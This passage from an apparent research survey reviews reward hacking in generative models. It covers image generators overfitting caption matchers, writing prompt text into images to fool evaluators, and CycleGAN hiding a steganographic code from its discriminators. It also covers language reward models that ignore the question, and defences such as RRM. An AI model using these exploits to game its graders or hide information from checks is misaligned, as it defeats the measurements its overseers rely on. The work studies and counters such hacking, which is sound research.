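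The researchers tested whether prompting alone could make the original FLUX's images realistic. They added words about realism to 200 prompts, but SRPO's model still did significantly better in human comparisons without those words. The rise in aesthetic ratings is also encouraging because the words were about realism, not beauty, though it is weaker evidence than it seems because a plastic sheen probably lowers ratings of both realism and aesthetics.

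The ablations suggest that the difference score is not a complete defence. Images again became oversaturated, with unnatural textures, when training left out the early steps or did not reduce the weight on late ones. According to the code notes, training too late in the process encourages hacking through colour. If the evaluator's preference for certain colours cancelled perfectly, the choice of steps should matter much less. Presumably some of that preference remains, either because it depends on the style words or because the two halves of the score have different weights.

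Replacing inversion with the plain difference made realism and texture slightly worse, but the results stayed competitive. The plain difference needs only two scores per image, so other training algorithms can use it, including those that can't calculate gradients through the evaluator.

### Other evaluators and other styles

SRPO also made images more realistic and detailed when the evaluator was PickScore or an ordinary CLIP model, and the researchers saw no reward hacking with either. The image model learned faster and more steadily with PickScore than with HPSv2.1, and visual quality was similar. Gains with CLIP were limited, which the researchers attribute to its lack of training on human preferences. The evidence is mostly sample images. According to the code notes, the control words were designed for HPSv2.1 and may work less well with PickScore.

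The researchers compared SRPO with another common remedy, combining reward models with opposing biases. HPSv2.1 tends towards oversaturated images and CLIP towards underexposed ones, so adding their scores should balance the two. In their example, a girl riding a wolf through a dark forest, the combination produced only a compromise between the two effects, while SRPO improved the texture. They argue that reweighting two rewards only changes how much of each bias the images have.

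An aesthetic evaluator that sees only the image gives it the same score under both prompts, so the difference is always zero. For such evaluators, Shen and colleagues compared the scores of a clean image and a slightly noisy copy, and they report that this also reduced hacking. This method compares two outputs rather than two prompts, and it works only if the unwanted preference affects both copies similarly.

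The choice of words matters because the evaluator has to recognise them. The researchers trained FLUX towards several styles. Annotators then compared images generated before and after training from 200 simple prompts, each with the style word added. "Painting", the most frequent style word in the HPSv2 training data, gave the best results. "Cyberpunk" was much rarer, and training on it left grid-like artefacts in the images. Annotators rated most of the cyberpunk images about the same as those from the original FLUX.

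Judging from the formula, this probably happens because adding a word the evaluator represents poorly hardly changes the text embedding, so C₁ − C₂ is likely to be short and to point in a partly accidental direction. Training still pushes the image's embedding that way, and a grid pattern may be an easy way to move it. The researchers got better results by pairing a rare word with common ones, such as "Renaissance-style" with "oil painting", although users still had to include the style word in their own prompts.

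### Outside tests and later training methods

*RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best independent evidence. It tested SRPO's model and the original FLUX.1-dev on prompts based on 1,000 real photographs. In one test, GPT-5 had to choose the more realistic of two images, one generated and one real. It chose the generated image 12.6% of the time for FLUX and 40.7% for SRPO, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell generated from real. Three synthetic-image detectors also rated SRPO's images as more convincing than FLUX's. SRPO's HPSv2.1 score was lower, however, at 29.7 against 31.2 for FLUX, on a scale 100 times that of the table above.

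This confirms the gain in realism with different prompts and judges. But Ye and colleagues consider SRPO's aesthetic quality lacking, which conflicts with the ratings from Tencent's annotators. The score from HPSv3, a newer evaluator trained partly on real photographs, also fell, from 13.6 to 12.4.

Ye and colleagues also trained FLUX.1-dev themselves with absolute scores. Its images beat real photographs 19.1% of the time with HPSv2.1 as the reward and 23.0% with PickScore, both well below SRPO's figure. They used a different training algorithm from SRPO's, so this isn't a controlled comparison. No independent group appears to have repeated SRPO's training with and without the subtraction.

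An absolute reward can do as well if the evaluator suits the task. Ye and colleagues' own method, RealGen, mainly rewards images for fooling two detectors of synthetic images, and it reached 43.4% against real photographs. One detector gives a probability that the image is "real" rather than "fake", which is nearly the same comparison that SRPO makes using HPSv2.1 and two phrases. SRPO has the advantage of needing no special detector, only a pair of phrases that an existing evaluator can interpret.

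Tencent has used SRPO in a much larger image generator, HunyuanImage 3.0, which has more than 80 billion parameters. According to the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), the final training stage combined SRPO with another in-house method to improve realism and clarity. The report credits SRPO with reducing oversaturation, incoherent lighting and poor skin texture, but doesn't measure its contribution separately.

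Much of the later research keeps absolute scores and tries to control them in other ways. *GARDO* (2025) found that ordinary group-relative training on FLUX.1-dev exploited HPSv2 and added unwanted details. It kept HPSv2 as the reward but changed the training method. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that a penalty for moving away from the original model only delayed the hacking. At the same reward, images with and without the penalty had similar faults. Combining several rewards delayed hacking and made it milder, but it could still take over with long enough training. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* gives its three rewards equal weight and reports that this worked consistently on two generators without tuning.

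Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, blame reward hacking on weak evaluators and the practice of setting the same target score for every prompt. In their tests, HPS predicted human preferences correctly 72.9% of the time and CLIP 60.3%, compared with about 88% for the two best evaluators. Their method estimates a realistic target for each prompt from 50 sample images and drops weak evaluators when signs of hacking appear. Human experts preferred its images to the original generator's 76% of the time. The SRPO results suggest that a weak evaluator may still be worth keeping, since HPSv2.1 was a poor measure of overall quality in the FLUX experiment but a good measure of whether an image looked like a photograph or a rendering.

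No pair of phrases can catch a fault that the evaluator doesn't register. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* found that every type of evaluator it studied was weak at detecting visual artefacts. *PortraitGen* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which standard evaluators scored a generated portrait with badly distorted hands above a real photograph. If distorted hands hardly affect the image's embedding, they hardly affect the difference score either.

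Li and colleagues, some of whom work at Tencent, therefore trained a new evaluator on 30,000 pairs of real and generated portraits to pick the image with more artificial features. It was right on more than 96% of new pairs, while the same model without this training was close to chance. They also put a real photograph into each group of images during group-relative training, so that the generator had an example better than anything it could produce. Shen and colleagues had similarly made FLUX's images even more realistic by replacing the generated images in SRPO's training with real photographs.

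## Images that pass the comparison without showing what was asked

Image generators have learned to score well on caption comparisons without showing everything their captions describe. An early case is the generator from Xu, Zhang and colleagues' *AttnGAN* (2017), which learned partly from a softmax over captions. On the standard test of the time, it and its successors scored higher than real photographs for matching their captions, but an object detector found far fewer of the requested objects in their images than in the photographs.

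### How AttnGAN compared captions

AttnGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator learns to produce images that other networks, called discriminators, can't distinguish from real photographs, while the discriminators learn to tell the two apart. Xu and colleagues added a second training signal from a model that measures how well an image matches a caption. This model turns the caption and the image into embeddings and scores their match twice, once for the whole sentence and once by comparing single words with regions of the image.

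For each image in a batch of 50, the matcher computes

share of caption i = exp(10 × R(image i, caption i)) ÷ the sum over all 50 captions j of exp(10 × R(image i, caption j))

where R is the fit. The loss is minus the logarithm of this share, plus a mirror-image term that compares each caption with the 50 images. The share is a softmax over instructions at a temperature of 0.1, and the alternatives are whatever captions happen to be in the batch. The matcher had learned from real images and captions beforehand and then stayed fixed. Xu and colleagues also tried letting it learn along with the generator, but this brought no improvement.

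They measured success with R-precision. For each generated image, the matcher ranks the real caption and 99 random ones by their similarity to the image. R-precision is the percentage of images for which the real caption ranks first, so random guessing would give 1%. The table shows the results on pictures of birds as the weight of the matching loss increased relative to the adversarial loss. The Inception score is an automatic measure that is high when a classifier identifies a distinct object in each image and a variety of objects overall.

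| Weight of the matching loss | R-precision | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| No matching loss | 10.4% | 3.98 |
| 0.1 | 16.6% | 4.19 |
| 1 | 35.0% | 4.35 |
| 5 | 58.7% | 4.35 |
| 10 | 63.9% | 4.29 |

Xu and colleagues took the rise in R-precision as evidence that the images followed their captions better, but they computed it with the same matcher that had supplied the training signal. The same problem arose when MineCLIP classified attempts by agents it had trained. Xu and colleagues also noticed sharp, detailed birds with several heads, eyes or tails. A red bird with two heads presumably still fits "this bird is red" better than it fits 99 other captions.

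### Higher scores than real photographs

Hinz, Heinrich and Wermter (2019), in *Semantic Object Accuracy for Generative Text-to-Image Synthesis*, computed R-precision for the original photographs in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with captions. They also devised a test that didn't use the matcher. They picked captions that mention one of 80 kinds of object, such as a pizza or a zebra, generated images from them and ran an object detector to check whether each image contained the object. The detection figures below are averages over the 80 kinds.

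| Images | R-precision | Requested object detected |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 68.6% | 75.0% |
| AttnGAN | 83.8% | 25.9% |
| Obj-GAN | 87.8% | 27.1% |
| DM-GAN | 91.9% | 33.4% |
| OP-GAN | 89.0% | 35.9% |

Generated images can have a higher R-precision than photographs without reward hacking. A photograph contains many things its caption leaves out, so one of the 99 random captions may suit it better, while a generator can draw only what its caption mentions. But this difference doesn't fully explain the higher scores, because the detector results show that the generators left out most of the objects mentioned in the captions.

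Hinz and colleagues think the generators had overfitted to the matcher. They noticed that images tended to be very white when the caption mentioned snow or skiing, very blue for surfing or beaches, and very green for grass. In a real photograph, a person or an animal often covers much of that background. Exaggerating the background works because the alternative captions are chosen at random. If the caption is "a person stands on a snowy hill" and none of the other 99 mentions snow, a plain white image could be enough to put the right caption near the top. With a near alternative such as "an empty snowy hill", the score would also have depended on whether the image showed the person, provided the matcher could tell the difference.

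R-precision was a fair guide to how people ranked the generators, except that it put DM-GAN above OP-GAN. In a study with 200 participants and 10,000 judgements, people saw one image from each of five generators and chose the one that depicted the caption best. They chose OP-GAN, which Hinz and colleagues had developed, 25.2% of the time and DM-GAN 22.4%. The detector also ranked OP-GAN above DM-GAN. However, it relies heavily on texture and can count a shapeless blob with black and white stripes as a zebra, so even the low detection rates overstate how well the generators did.

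### Grading with a separate encoder

One remedy is to compute R-precision with a model that was not used in training. Zhang, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning for Text-to-Image Generation*, used encoders trained on a different collection of images and captions. Photographs scored 69.4%, about the same as before, but OP-GAN fell from 89.0% to 49.8%. The test still compared each caption with random ones, so most of OP-GAN's lead over photographs must have come from the shared encoder.

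In the same year, Park, Azadi and colleagues came closer to a control in *Benchmark for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*. They trained three generators on captioned pictures of birds and flowers, then graded them with the usual matcher and with a version of CLIP adapted to those pictures. Two of the generators, DM-GAN and ControlGAN, had trained on the matcher's loss, and the third, DF-GAN, had not. These are the results for captions with familiar combinations of adjective and noun.

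| Generator | Trained on the matcher | Birds, matcher | Birds, CLIP | Flowers, matcher | Flowers, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM-GAN | Yes | 64.6% | 53.5% | 61.2% | 49.1% |
| ControlGAN | Yes | 56.4% | 39.5% | 56.1% | 33.2% |
| DF-GAN | No | 32.8% | 29.1% | 41.5% | 43.5% |

Switching to CLIP lowered the scores of the two generators that had trained on the matcher by between 11 and 23 points, while DF-GAN's scores hardly changed. CLIP was slightly better than the matcher at pairing real photographs with their captions, so the drop doesn't mean that CLIP was less accurate. On flowers, ControlGAN scored 15 points higher than DF-GAN with the matcher but 10 points lower with CLIP.

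Park and colleagues then tested both graders with near alternatives. They swapped adjectives in a caption, such as changing a red beak to a blue one, and asked people which caption better matched a generated image. On the colours of birds, CLIP agreed with people 56% of the time and the matcher 55%, where chance is 50%. People agreed with each other 82% of the time. On the colours of flowers, CLIP reached 65% and the matcher 52%. CLIP was a fairer grader because it had not been used in training, but it was still poor at detecting small differences.

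The comparison was still useful as a training signal. Zhang and colleagues trained their own generator, XMC-GAN, with and without a softmax loss over captions. Adding the loss raised R-precision under the separate encoder from 21.4% to 53.6%, and the share of requested objects that the detector found from 9.0% to 24.6%. In another test, they added layers to the part of the discriminator that compares images with captions. The discriminator then matched generated images to their captions more accurately (88.6% against 76.6%), but the images became less realistic. They attribute this to the discriminator overfitting to the matching task and so giving the generator poorer guidance.

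The finished XMC-GAN scored 71.0% under the separate encoder, slightly above photographs, although the detector found the requested objects in only 50.9% of its images. An image can therefore still score well against random captions without showing the requested objects. XMC-GAN was still a real improvement. When people ranked its images against those of three other generators, they put it first for matching the caption 74.1% of the time. They seldom put CP-GAN, one of the other three, first, even though it had scored 77.0% on the detector test, higher than photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the detector test, though not used in training, fails to penalise a generator that draws nearly the same good example of each object every time.

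A separate grader may also come to share components with newer image generators. *DSE-GAN* (2022) used an adapted version of CLIP for grading for the same reason as Park and colleagues, but Stable Diffusion, released that year, uses CLIP's text encoder to process its prompts. According to *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023), this biases CLIP towards Stable Diffusion's images, which again scored higher than the real ones. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 92.8 on the paper's CLIP-based measure, but human raters judged that only 29% of its images followed the prompt strictly and had no major deformities. Training on better captions raised that share to 48%, while the CLIP-based score rose only to 93.8.

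### Written words

An image can also pass the comparison by displaying its instruction as written text. In a typographic attack, an evaluator responds to a written word as if the thing it names were in the picture. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues described this weakness in CLIP in 2021. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues reported that an image generator learned to exploit it during training.

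The evaluator was LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. It wrote a short description of each generated picture, and the reward was the similarity between this description and the prompt. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to add text that loosely resembled the number. One picture showed eight turtles under the lettering "sixx ttutttas". The spelling only had to be close enough to influence LLaVA's description.

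That reward was absolute. Near alternatives would probably not have removed the exploit and might have strengthened it, but this is an inference, and Black and colleagues did not test it. Suppose the prompt is "six turtles", the alternatives are "five turtles" and "seven turtles", and the evaluator can read but can't count that high. A correct picture without lettering then scores the same on all three prompts and gets a softmax share of 0.33 for "six turtles". If legible lettering adds 2 points to the "six turtles" score only, the share rises to 0.79 at temperature 1. With two unrelated alternatives that score 4 points lower, the picture without lettering would have a share of 0.96, and the lettering would add only about 0.03.

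The lettering names only its own instruction, like the written words "two dogs" in the invented example, so its effect does not cancel in the comparison. Near alternatives make lettering more valuable because they concentrate the reward on the number, which the evaluator recognizes more easily in writing than in a picture of the objects. An evaluator that could count would reduce the incentive to use lettering. Adding an alternative that describes the trick, such as "a sign that says six turtles", might also reduce it, because that alternative would take some of the share away from an image with lettering.

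Unrequested text is still a problem in 2026. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* examines 205 failures of a generator trained for the paper and identifies garbled or unrequested lettering as one of two recurring faults. In one example, garbled strings appeared on a napkin although the prompt asked for no text. Such strings do not spell out the prompt. If an evaluator scores images with lettering higher whatever the prompt, a contrastive score would cancel that preference.

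They penalised the fault directly instead. During training, a model that can answer questions about images checks for the unwanted text, but only for prompts where such text would be a fault. If it finds any, the reward becomes

preference reward − max(preference reward, 0)

so a positive preference reward drops to zero and a negative one stays as it was. An image without the fault earns nothing extra. In the alternative they tested, passing the check counted as a reward of its own, which gave the generator another target to exploit. An AI judge preferred the images of the generator trained with the veto to the original model's 63.5% of the time, compared with 52.6% for the one trained with the added reward. Training with no check at all gave 64.2%, so the veto did not raise the overall win rate, but clean text accounted for a larger share of the wins (9% against 3%).

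### A hidden copy of the input

Lettering is visible, but *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a generator whose images identified its input in ways people could hardly see.

CycleGAN translates images from one type to another, such as aerial photographs to street maps, without matched pairs. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and a second network, G, turns the map back into a photograph. Discriminators check that the results look like real maps and real photographs. Another loss measures the difference between G(F(x)) and x, so that the map has to preserve the content of the photograph.

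This requirement can't be met using only what a map normally shows, because many photographs that differ in details such as roof colour or the position of trees correspond to the same map. Yet in one test, G restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed solid grey there. When Chu and colleagues amplified the map's contrast, they found fine variation across areas that had looked empty. F had stored details of the photograph in a faint pattern, and G had learned to use that pattern to restore them.

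The code was fragile. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the code. Noise that varied slowly across the image did little harm. The details therefore came mostly from the fine pattern rather than the visible map.

Chu and colleagues also held G fixed and searched for maps that would make it produce a photograph of their choice. An imperceptible change to virtually any map was enough, and the necessary change became smaller as CycleGAN's training went on. F and G trained towards the same goal, so G was in effect learning to respond to the hidden code.

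CycleGAN's loss rewards reconstructing the input and involves no alternative instructions. A contrastive score only requires the evaluator to pick one instruction out of a few, which takes far less information than rebuilding a photograph. If the evaluator learned from the generator's own images, a faint code should therefore satisfy a contrastive score even more easily than CycleGAN's loss. Such images would be similar to the robot skills that differed only in pose.

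### Safeguards for each exploit

Freezing the evaluator keeps it from learning a private code, as in the coloured-border example. Zhang and colleagues instead kept training the part of XMC-GAN's discriminator that compares images with captions, but only on real images. They did this because early generated images are often unrecognisable and would spoil its training, but it should also have kept the discriminator from learning a code from the generator. Freezing does not stop generators from overfitting to the evaluator, as happened with AttnGAN's frozen matcher. A frozen evaluator may also respond to imperceptible patterns it was never trained to detect, and training that uses the evaluator's gradients, as SRPO does, is well suited to finding such patterns.

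A separate grader reveals that a generator has overfitted to one evaluator. It should also expose a private code, since no other network has learned to recognize it. But the grader only detects the problem, and once developers train on its scores, they need another one. It offers little protection against written words if it responds to them as the first evaluator does, or against white backgrounds if it also uses randomly chosen captions for comparison. Catching those exploits requires a grader that works differently, such as an object detector or a person.

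Realism checks look for visible faults such as deformed objects and, in some checks, stray text. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* introduces one called ArtifactReward, which scores an image by the probability that a model answers "no" when asked whether it contains unrealistic artefacts. On 202 pairs of images with and without such faults, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 39% to 68% for eight other evaluators. Adding it to a reward based on HPS raised realism on a benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58. Consistency with the prompt barely changed, from 0.296 to 0.300. This is to be expected, because a realistic picture of an empty snowy hill would pass the check even if the prompt had asked for a person.

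A realism check doesn't stop hidden codes either. CycleGAN's discriminators were realism checks, and they didn't catch the code. The code was fragile, so another defence might be to add slight noise to each image, or compress it, before the evaluator sees it. That would have destroyed the code Chu and colleagues found, but a generator trained this way might learn a more robust code.

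## Language reward models that overlook the question

Unlike CLIP, models that evaluate chatbot answers are not usually trained to match outputs to instructions. They learn only to choose between answers to the same question, and Mao and colleagues pointed out that they can do this without using the question. Several groups have measured how much these models use the question, and have tried to make them use it more by training them on answers paired with the wrong question.

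### Similar questions with different answers

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, built a test called Contrast Instructions. Each item consists of two similar instructions and the right answer to each. One item asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow) and in additive ones (red, green and blue). The items come from four datasets covering question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. The researchers kept pairs of instructions whose embeddings had a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, so that the wording would be similar but the meaning different.

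The test has two measures. Response consistency holds the instruction fixed and checks whether its own answer scores higher than the other answer, r(x₁, y₁) > r(x₁, y₂). Instruction consistency holds the answer fixed and checks whether it scores higher under its own instruction than under the other, r(x₁, y₁) > r(x₂, y₁), which is equivalent to a positive difference score.

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small open language model, as an evaluator on each of the four datasets. For comparison, three of the researchers judged 100 items and took the majority vote. The figures are percentages averaged over the datasets.

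| | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary evaluator | 53.6 | 49.4 |
| Evaluator with both repairs | 57.3 | 54.1 |
| People | 82.8 | 81.7 |

The same evaluators were right 75.6% of the time on the usual test, which asks for the better of two answers to one question, so that test had not revealed the problem. Response consistency was lowest on summaries, at 47.7%. Not all of the summary items were subtle, since one pairs an article about a woman who lost her home in a storm with an article about a couple's fertility treatment.

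Strictly, an evaluator can fail either measure without ignoring the instruction. In the four-part split, response consistency includes the gap between the two answers' output-only parts, and instruction consistency includes the gap between the two instruction parts, a(x₁) − a(x₂). Training on pairs of answers to one question never settles the instruction parts. A cleaner test would use all four scores:

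r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂) − r(x₁, y₂) − r(x₂, y₁)

Both kinds of offset cancel here, leaving only the interaction between question and answer. Low response consistency is still bad for training a chatbot, whatever its cause, because the evaluator will pick the wrong answer.

Shen and colleagues proposed two repairs. ConvexDA makes five variants of each training example by replacing words in the answers with synonyms, then trains on one of the more extreme variants in place of the original. After training, RewardFusion averages an answer's score with the scores of very similar training examples. Together, the two repairs added four or five points. The researchers kept both repairs independent of the test's format so that the evaluator wouldn't just learn the test. As a result, the evaluator was never trained on an answer paired with the wrong question, which may be why the gains were small.

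For their chatbot experiment, they did train on the test's format, fine-tuning an evaluator on contrasting pairs from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. They used this evaluator to train one LLaMA-7B chatbot and an ordinary evaluator to train another. On 500 new questions, raters preferred the first chatbot's answer 42.2% of the time and the second's 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the first chatbot scored 3.89 to the second's 3.44 on single questions, and 3.18 to 2.39 on longer conversations.

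Raters also judged three qualities separately. Usefulness rose from 50.9% to 57.8%, while relevance stayed at about 92% and factuality at about 50%. The chatbot had seldom been off topic, so a better grasp of the question made its answers more direct. Only one chatbot was trained per evaluator, so some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs.

### Newer evaluators

Mao and colleagues ran a related test on QRM-Llama3-8B, a more recent reward model. They measured the gap between its scores for a preferred and a rejected answer, then measured it again after replacing the question with random others from the dataset. The new gaps were centred on the original values, as though the question made no difference.

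Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (*Poolwise*, 2026) found what looks like the opposite. They used six released evaluators of 7 to 8 billion parameters to score each answer under its own prompt and under four random ones. The answer's own prompt received the highest score 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. When they replaced every answer with the same polite stock reply, this rate fell to chance, so the evaluators were responding to the match between prompt and answer.

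The two findings are compatible. Suppose an evaluator gives a good answer 8 and a weaker one 6 under their own question, and 2 and 0 under a random question. Each answer scores 6 points higher under its own question, but the gap between the two answers is 2 points either way. The scores reflect whether the answers are on topic, but the preference between them is based on something unrelated to the question. That may be a legitimate quality, such as clear writing, or it may be length and formatting, which a chatbot can easily exploit.

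Five of the six reward models also did less well when the wrong prompt was related to the right one. A random wrong prompt lowered their scores by 3.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, but a related prompt asking for something else lowered them by only 1.7 to 2.6. For the sixth, from the Tulu 3 project, the drop was about 1.1 in both cases.

The type of training matters too. Replacing the prompt with a random wrong one lowered scores by about 2.8 standard deviations in small evaluators that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained on numerical ratings, and by about 2.0 in those they trained on pairs. This fits Mao and colleagues' explanation that training on pairs does little to teach an evaluator to use the question.

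### RRM: answers to other questions must lose

In *RRM* (short for "robust reward model"), Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, tried to correct this with training data. They describe the problem with a causal graph. The question and its two answers together determine S, how much better one answer serves the question than the other. The two answers alone determine A, artefacts such as length, bold type, bullet points and stock openings. The preference label C should depend only on S.

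Ordinary training data can't always show whether artefacts influenced the labels, because the labels look the same either way when S and A rise and fall together. For instance, if the preferred answer is longer in 80% of pairs, an evaluator can be right 80% of the time by always choosing the longer one.

To separate the two, RRM borrows answers from other questions. For each question, a program draws two other examples at random, so there are six answers, two of the question's own and four borrowed. They form 15 pairs:

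| Pairs | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The original pair | 1 | The answer people preferred wins |
| One own answer and one borrowed answer | 8 | The own answer wins |
| Two borrowed answers | 6 | Tie |

An answer borrowed from another question is as likely to be long or neatly formatted as one written for the question itself, so these features no longer predict the winner in the eight mixed pairs. The six ties, where neither answer addresses the question, train the evaluator to score both equally even if one is longer or better formatted.

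RRM treats everything that depends only on the answer as an artefact, including good writing. If two answers both address the wrong question, they must tie, even if one is fluent and the other clumsy. But the original pairs still reward good writing, so RRM doesn't discard general quality entirely, whereas a contrastive score would.

Adding fourteen pairs for each original would have made a very large dataset, and Liu and colleagues note that most of the added pairs can be too easy to learn from. They took a random half of the added pairs and kept only those on which an ordinary evaluator's predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. The dataset grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million, so about a third of the sampled pairs passed this filter.

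### What RRM changed

Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary evaluator and an RRM evaluator from the same model, Gemma-2-9b-it. Each reads a question with two answers and picks the better one. RewardBench, a standard test of evaluators, gave these accuracies in per cent:

| Evaluator | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 80.6 |
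| RRM | 96.5 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 84.2 |

The gain on difficult chat questions was large, but accuracy on reasoning fell by four points. Liu and colleagues suggest that artefacts matter less in maths and coding, where an answer can be checked against a known solution.

They then used the evaluators to improve a chatbot, both through best-of-n selection and through direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a chatbot on pairs of better and worse answers, and here the evaluator chose these pairs from the chatbot's own output. AlpacaEval-2 measures how often the resulting answers beat GPT-4's, and its length-controlled version corrects statistically for the advantage of longer answers. ODIN, a rival method, separates quality from length but does not address other artefacts.

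| Method | Evaluator | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | Ordinary | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
| Best of 8 | RRM | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| Best of 64 | RRM | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| DPO | ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| DPO | RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

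RRM's answers were much shorter, although the method does not explicitly address length. Selecting from 64 candidates instead of 8 raised the length-controlled win rate by 15 points with RRM and by less than 4 with the ordinary evaluator, as one would expect if the ordinary evaluator based much of its selection among the extra candidates on artefacts.

Much of the improvement seems to come from length, though, since the plain win rate rose by only two to five points. On MT-Bench, DPO scored 7.27 with the ordinary evaluator, 8.31 with RRM and 8.39 with ODIN, so correcting for length alone did at least as well there as RRM. RRM's higher win rates on AlpacaEval-2 suggest that it also removed something besides length bias. Leaving out the ties made little difference, as the length-controlled win rate was 51.7% and the MT-Bench score was 8.44.

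A test with a planted artefact gives clearer evidence that RRM resists exploitation. Liu and colleagues added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to a random tenth of the preferred answers in the original data, then trained an ordinary evaluator and an RRM evaluator on it. They then added the same words at random to between 5% and 50% of a chatbot's answers and had each evaluator choose the best of 8 or 64. An evaluator unaffected by the phrase would choose answers containing it about as often as they occurred. The RRM evaluator favoured them less than the ordinary one did.

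In the original data, whenever only one answer in a pair had the phrase, that answer won. In the eight mixed pairs, the phrase is equally common among winners and losers. Across the original and mixed pairs together, before any filtering, an answer wins about 56% of the time when it alone has the phrase, and the ties weaken the link further. The added pairs therefore dilute the artefact without removing it completely, whereas Liu and colleagues conclude from their formal argument that no causal link remains.

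### Choosing pairs by their prompt-free gap

Mao and colleagues use swapped questions to decide which pairs to train on. At each step they estimate the prompt-free gap, the part of the evaluator's preference between two answers that persists when the question changes. They train on pairs where this gap is small or favours the rejected answer, and put the others back for later. When the gap is large, the evaluator can rank the pair correctly without the question, and more training on that pair might strengthen its tendency to ignore the question.

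They first tested this on a dataset in which 80% of the preferred answers were longer. For an evaluator with only 1 billion parameters, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 50.6% with ordinary training to 55.8%.

In another test, they copied half of the examples and added a sentence to each copied question asking for an answer as long or as short as possible, whichever made the previously rejected answer the right one. Each copy was thus a near alternative to its original, with the opposite label. Adding the copies lowered accuracy under ordinary training from 52.0% to 46.4%, and the evaluator largely learned to prefer the answers people had originally rejected. Selecting pairs by the prompt-free gap brought accuracy back to 51.6%, mainly by favouring the original examples. Training on near alternatives can therefore do harm if they offer a shortcut that is easier to learn than the intended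 distinction.

Mao and colleagues compared their method with RRM on 300,000 ordinary preference pairs. With LLaMA-3-8B as the base, average accuracy was 72% after ordinary training, 77% with RRM and 82% with their method. When evaluators trained on another dataset selected the best of 32 answers, the length-controlled win rates were 35.8% with ordinary training, 41.1% with RRM and 44.7% with their method.

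They decided against using the part of the reward that depends on the question as the reward itself, because their split assumes that this part and the rest add up to the whole. If that assumption is wrong, the estimates may be too inaccurate to serve as scores, though still good enough for choosing training pairs.

### Recovering the question from the answer

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, start from the idea that a faithful answer should reveal what the question was. They train a decoder to predict the question's embedding from features of the answer. The score is the prediction error,

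error(x, y) = ‖p(y) − e(x)‖²

where e(x) is the question's embedding and p(y) is the decoder's prediction. A lower error means a closer match. Variational Intrinsic Control used a similar idea for agents.

The decoder trains on 20,000 questions with four answers each, three of them from different large language models. The four answers should share the question's intent, while their stylistic quirks differ and tend to average out. Lu and colleagues prove that the prediction then depends almost entirely on the intent, if artefacts are independent of the question and add to the answer's embedding. They would not be independent if all the models shared a habit for one type of question.

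The error also has an output-only part, as multiplying out the square shows:

error(x, y) = ‖p(y)‖² − 2 p(y)·e(x) + ‖e(x)‖²

The first term does not depend on the question. A vague answer whose predicted question is close to the average of all questions could therefore get a fairly low error for many questions. Subtracting the error under an alternative question would cancel this term, but the method uses no alternatives.

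The decoder's only role is in training the evaluator. Ordinary training raises the probability σ(r₁ − r₂) that the preferred answer beats the rejected one, where σ turns a gap in scores into a probability. Lu and colleagues replace this with

σ( r₁ − r₂ + k × (error₁ − error₂) )

If the preferred answer matches the question better, the added term is negative, and the evaluator has to learn a wider gap between its scores for the two answers to compensate. Its learned score is roughly the ordinary score minus k times the error, and it doesn't need the decoder after training. The errors of preferred and rejected answers differ so little that k had to be very large (64,000 for the bigger evaluator).

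To test the decoder, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 300 good answers to be longer or more sycophantic. The decoder's error was lower for the original in 87.7% of cases. This fell to 79.3% with one answer per question instead of four, and to 83.3% with one answer each for four times as many questions, so having several answers to the same question helped. However, the decoder did no better than chance (48.7%) at telling answers people had preferred from those they had rejected.

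The table shows RewardBench accuracy in per cent for evaluators based on Gemma-2-9B-it. The last column weights each category by its number of pairs.

| Evaluator | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.4 | 63.4 | 89.7 | 82.9 | 83.2 |
| RRM, retrained | 97.2 | 68.0 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 85.9 |
| With the decoder | 94.7 | 68.9 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 86.8 |

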